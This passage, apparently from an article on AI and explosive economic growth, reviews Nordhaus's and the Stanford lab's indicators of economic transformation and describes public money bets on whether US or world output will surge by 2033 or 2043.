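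| Capital's share of income rises | yes | Strong evidence; labour's share is at a record low of 52.7%, according to BLS |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | no | Dropped, because in an explosion the ratio might eventually fall |
| Computers and software become a larger part of the capital stock | yes | Mild evidence for equipment, strong evidence for software and research |
| Large productivity gains escape the statistics | no | Dropped for lack of regular data |

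Nordhaus defined the explosion as growth above 20% a year, which in his model happens once capital receives about 80% of income. He extrapolated capital's rising share and got a date of about 2100, give or take 20 years. The latest figure gives almost the same date, despite nearly ten years of progress in AI since then. If capital and other non-labour income now make up 47.3% of output and gain 0.47 percentage points a year, they will reach 80% around 2096.

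Even the rise so far may have little to do with AI. On a somewhat different measure, labour's share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released. Haver Analytics finds that AI investment had not pushed it down further by early 2026.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* reports no decisive evidence of an economic transformation. In its update of 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. Real interest rates, one of the four mild indicators, should rise before an explosion in growth, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save.

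The lab's method makes a positive result fairly easy to get. It compares recent data with each indicator's trend level in 2010, so a share that has been climbing since the 1990s counts as evidence if it keeps climbing. Both strong results are of this kind. By chance alone, two or three of the twelve indicators would reach at least the mild category.

An explosion also doesn't require passing all the tests, so they are better at confirming that one has begun than at ruling one out. In *Data-Driven Automation*, output becomes infinite in finite time even though σ is below one, because machines eventually learn every task. If the largest gains come from the last tasks, as Erdil and Besiroglu expect, the growth figures will look ordinary until quite late.

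### Betting on growth

Some of the people in this dispute have agreed to test it with a bet. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which Moll and four others agreed in August 2026. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per head in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Using the earlier peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as "heads", even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

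| Expects 15% growth by 2033 | Stake | Doesn't expect it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill, philosopher | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20%. Presumably Moll thinks the chance is lower and MacAskill thinks it is higher. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but regards the disagreement as genuine. The 20% isn't a precise measure of anyone's belief, partly because money would be worth less to the winners if everyone had just become much richer.

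Moll could also win the bet and still be wrong about growth. He would win if the US economy grew by 12% a year from 2030, even though he and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely. And if explosive growth hasn't happened by 2033, it could still happen later. Someone who gives it a 30% chance by 2033 and a 70% chance by 2043 should, in that case, still give it a 57% chance of happening in the decade after 2033.

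*Explosive Growth Bet*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog Bet On It, describes a longer bet covering that decade, between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if world output or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous peak in any year before 2043. Caplan offered to bet against Barnett on the same theme. The energy condition is sensible because people's taste for human-made goods could hold down measured GDP even as factories, robots and data centres multiplied.
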